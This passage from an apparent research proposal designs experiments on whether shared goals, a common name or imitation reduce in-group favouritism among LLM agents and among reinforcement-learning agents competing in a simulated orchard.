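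These numbers are manageable. Chen ran thousands of societies, and *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 independent runs of a simulated forum. *The Energy Society* (2026), a study of agents under pressure to survive, used only five runs per setting and notes that this left it without enough statistical power. With five societies per condition, the test sketched here could reliably detect only differences larger than about 2 points. The test would also have to cover several models, because average cooperation rates for the twelve models in Bin Tareaf's study ranged from 0 to 100% in the same game.

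### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about when favouritism should fall and whether it should return:

| Situation | Mutual need | Common identity | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common name only | No change | Falls at once | No change until others act differently |
| Impossible shared goal | No change | Falls if the goal makes them feel like one group | Falls only if the log shows fair conduct |
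| Endless shared goal | Falls once they see the need | Falls once they feel like one group | Falls gradually as fair conduct accumulates |
| After the goal ends | Returns | Stays low while they still feel like one group | Stays low while conduct stays fair |

The endless goal can't separate the explanations by itself, because a real need will usually produce fair conduct as well. A follow-up could delete every mention of the goal from those societies' logs and give the edited logs to new agents with the same hostile history. If the new agents become just as fair, the conduct was enough without the goal. The reverse test would keep the goal but script a log in which the other group withholds its work. If agents imitate what they see in the log or repay bad treatment, they should stay hostile. If favouritism falls anyway, recitation becomes a serious possibility.

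*The Contagion Tensor* (2026) recommends the same approach for simulations generally, which is to switch off the part that could produce the result by design, keep everything else fixed and measure again.

The full hypothesis would gain strong support if the impossible goal reduced favouritism and harm more than the common name did, and if the reduction lasted. If both worked equally well, telling the agents that they belonged together would have been enough. An endless goal should also outperform separate goals with equally visible progress, since steady success may make agents friendlier whether or not they share it. If language models respond to any mention of a shared goal as an instruction to be nice, favouritism may fall at once in all three shared-goal conditions but not with the common name. That result would still be useful to an operator, but none of the three explanations would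 account for it.

### A version for reinforcement-learning agents

In the matching experiment, two teams of untrained agents learn in a simulated orchard. Agents see each other's team colours in half of the runs and a uniform grey in the rest. The teams first compete for apples, and can take them from each other for a small penalty, until raiding the other team becomes a habit. The researcher then changes the rewards and continues training.

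With no goal, the rewards stay the same. With separate goals, each team earns a bonus for its own project. With a reachable shared goal, both teams earn a bonus for finishing a project that needs both of them. With an endless shared goal, both earn a little for every step of progress. With an impossible shared goal, the promised bonus never arrives. The equivalent of a common name is a mark that all the agents wear beside their team colours. The tests use frozen copies of the agents, so the agents don't learn from being tested.

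An agent that learns from scratch receives exactly the same rewards with an impossible goal as with no goal. The two conditions should therefore give the same results, apart from chance, and a consistent difference would point to a mistake in the program. A more interesting version trains the agents on reachable projects, each announced by a lit beacon, before the competition begins. The researcher later lights the beacon for a project that can't succeed and records how long the teams work together. Any cooperation would come from the agents' earlier training, which linked the beacon to a bonus, and it should fade as they learn that the bonus no longer comes.

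If mutual need is what reduces raids, they will fall only when the other team's work increases an agent's own reward, and will return if training continues after that reward ends. A common mark should have no effect, because these agents have no concept of a group for it to evoke. If it did reduce raids, the most likely reason would be that the network was mistaking outsiders for teammates. These agents also can't copy fair conduct from a log, but the researcher can replace one team with scripted partners that never raid. If the other team stops raiding them without a shared reward, experience of fair treatment is enough to stop raids.

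Here the independent unit is a whole training run with its own random seed. The estimate of 23 doesn't apply, because nobody has measured how much such runs vary.
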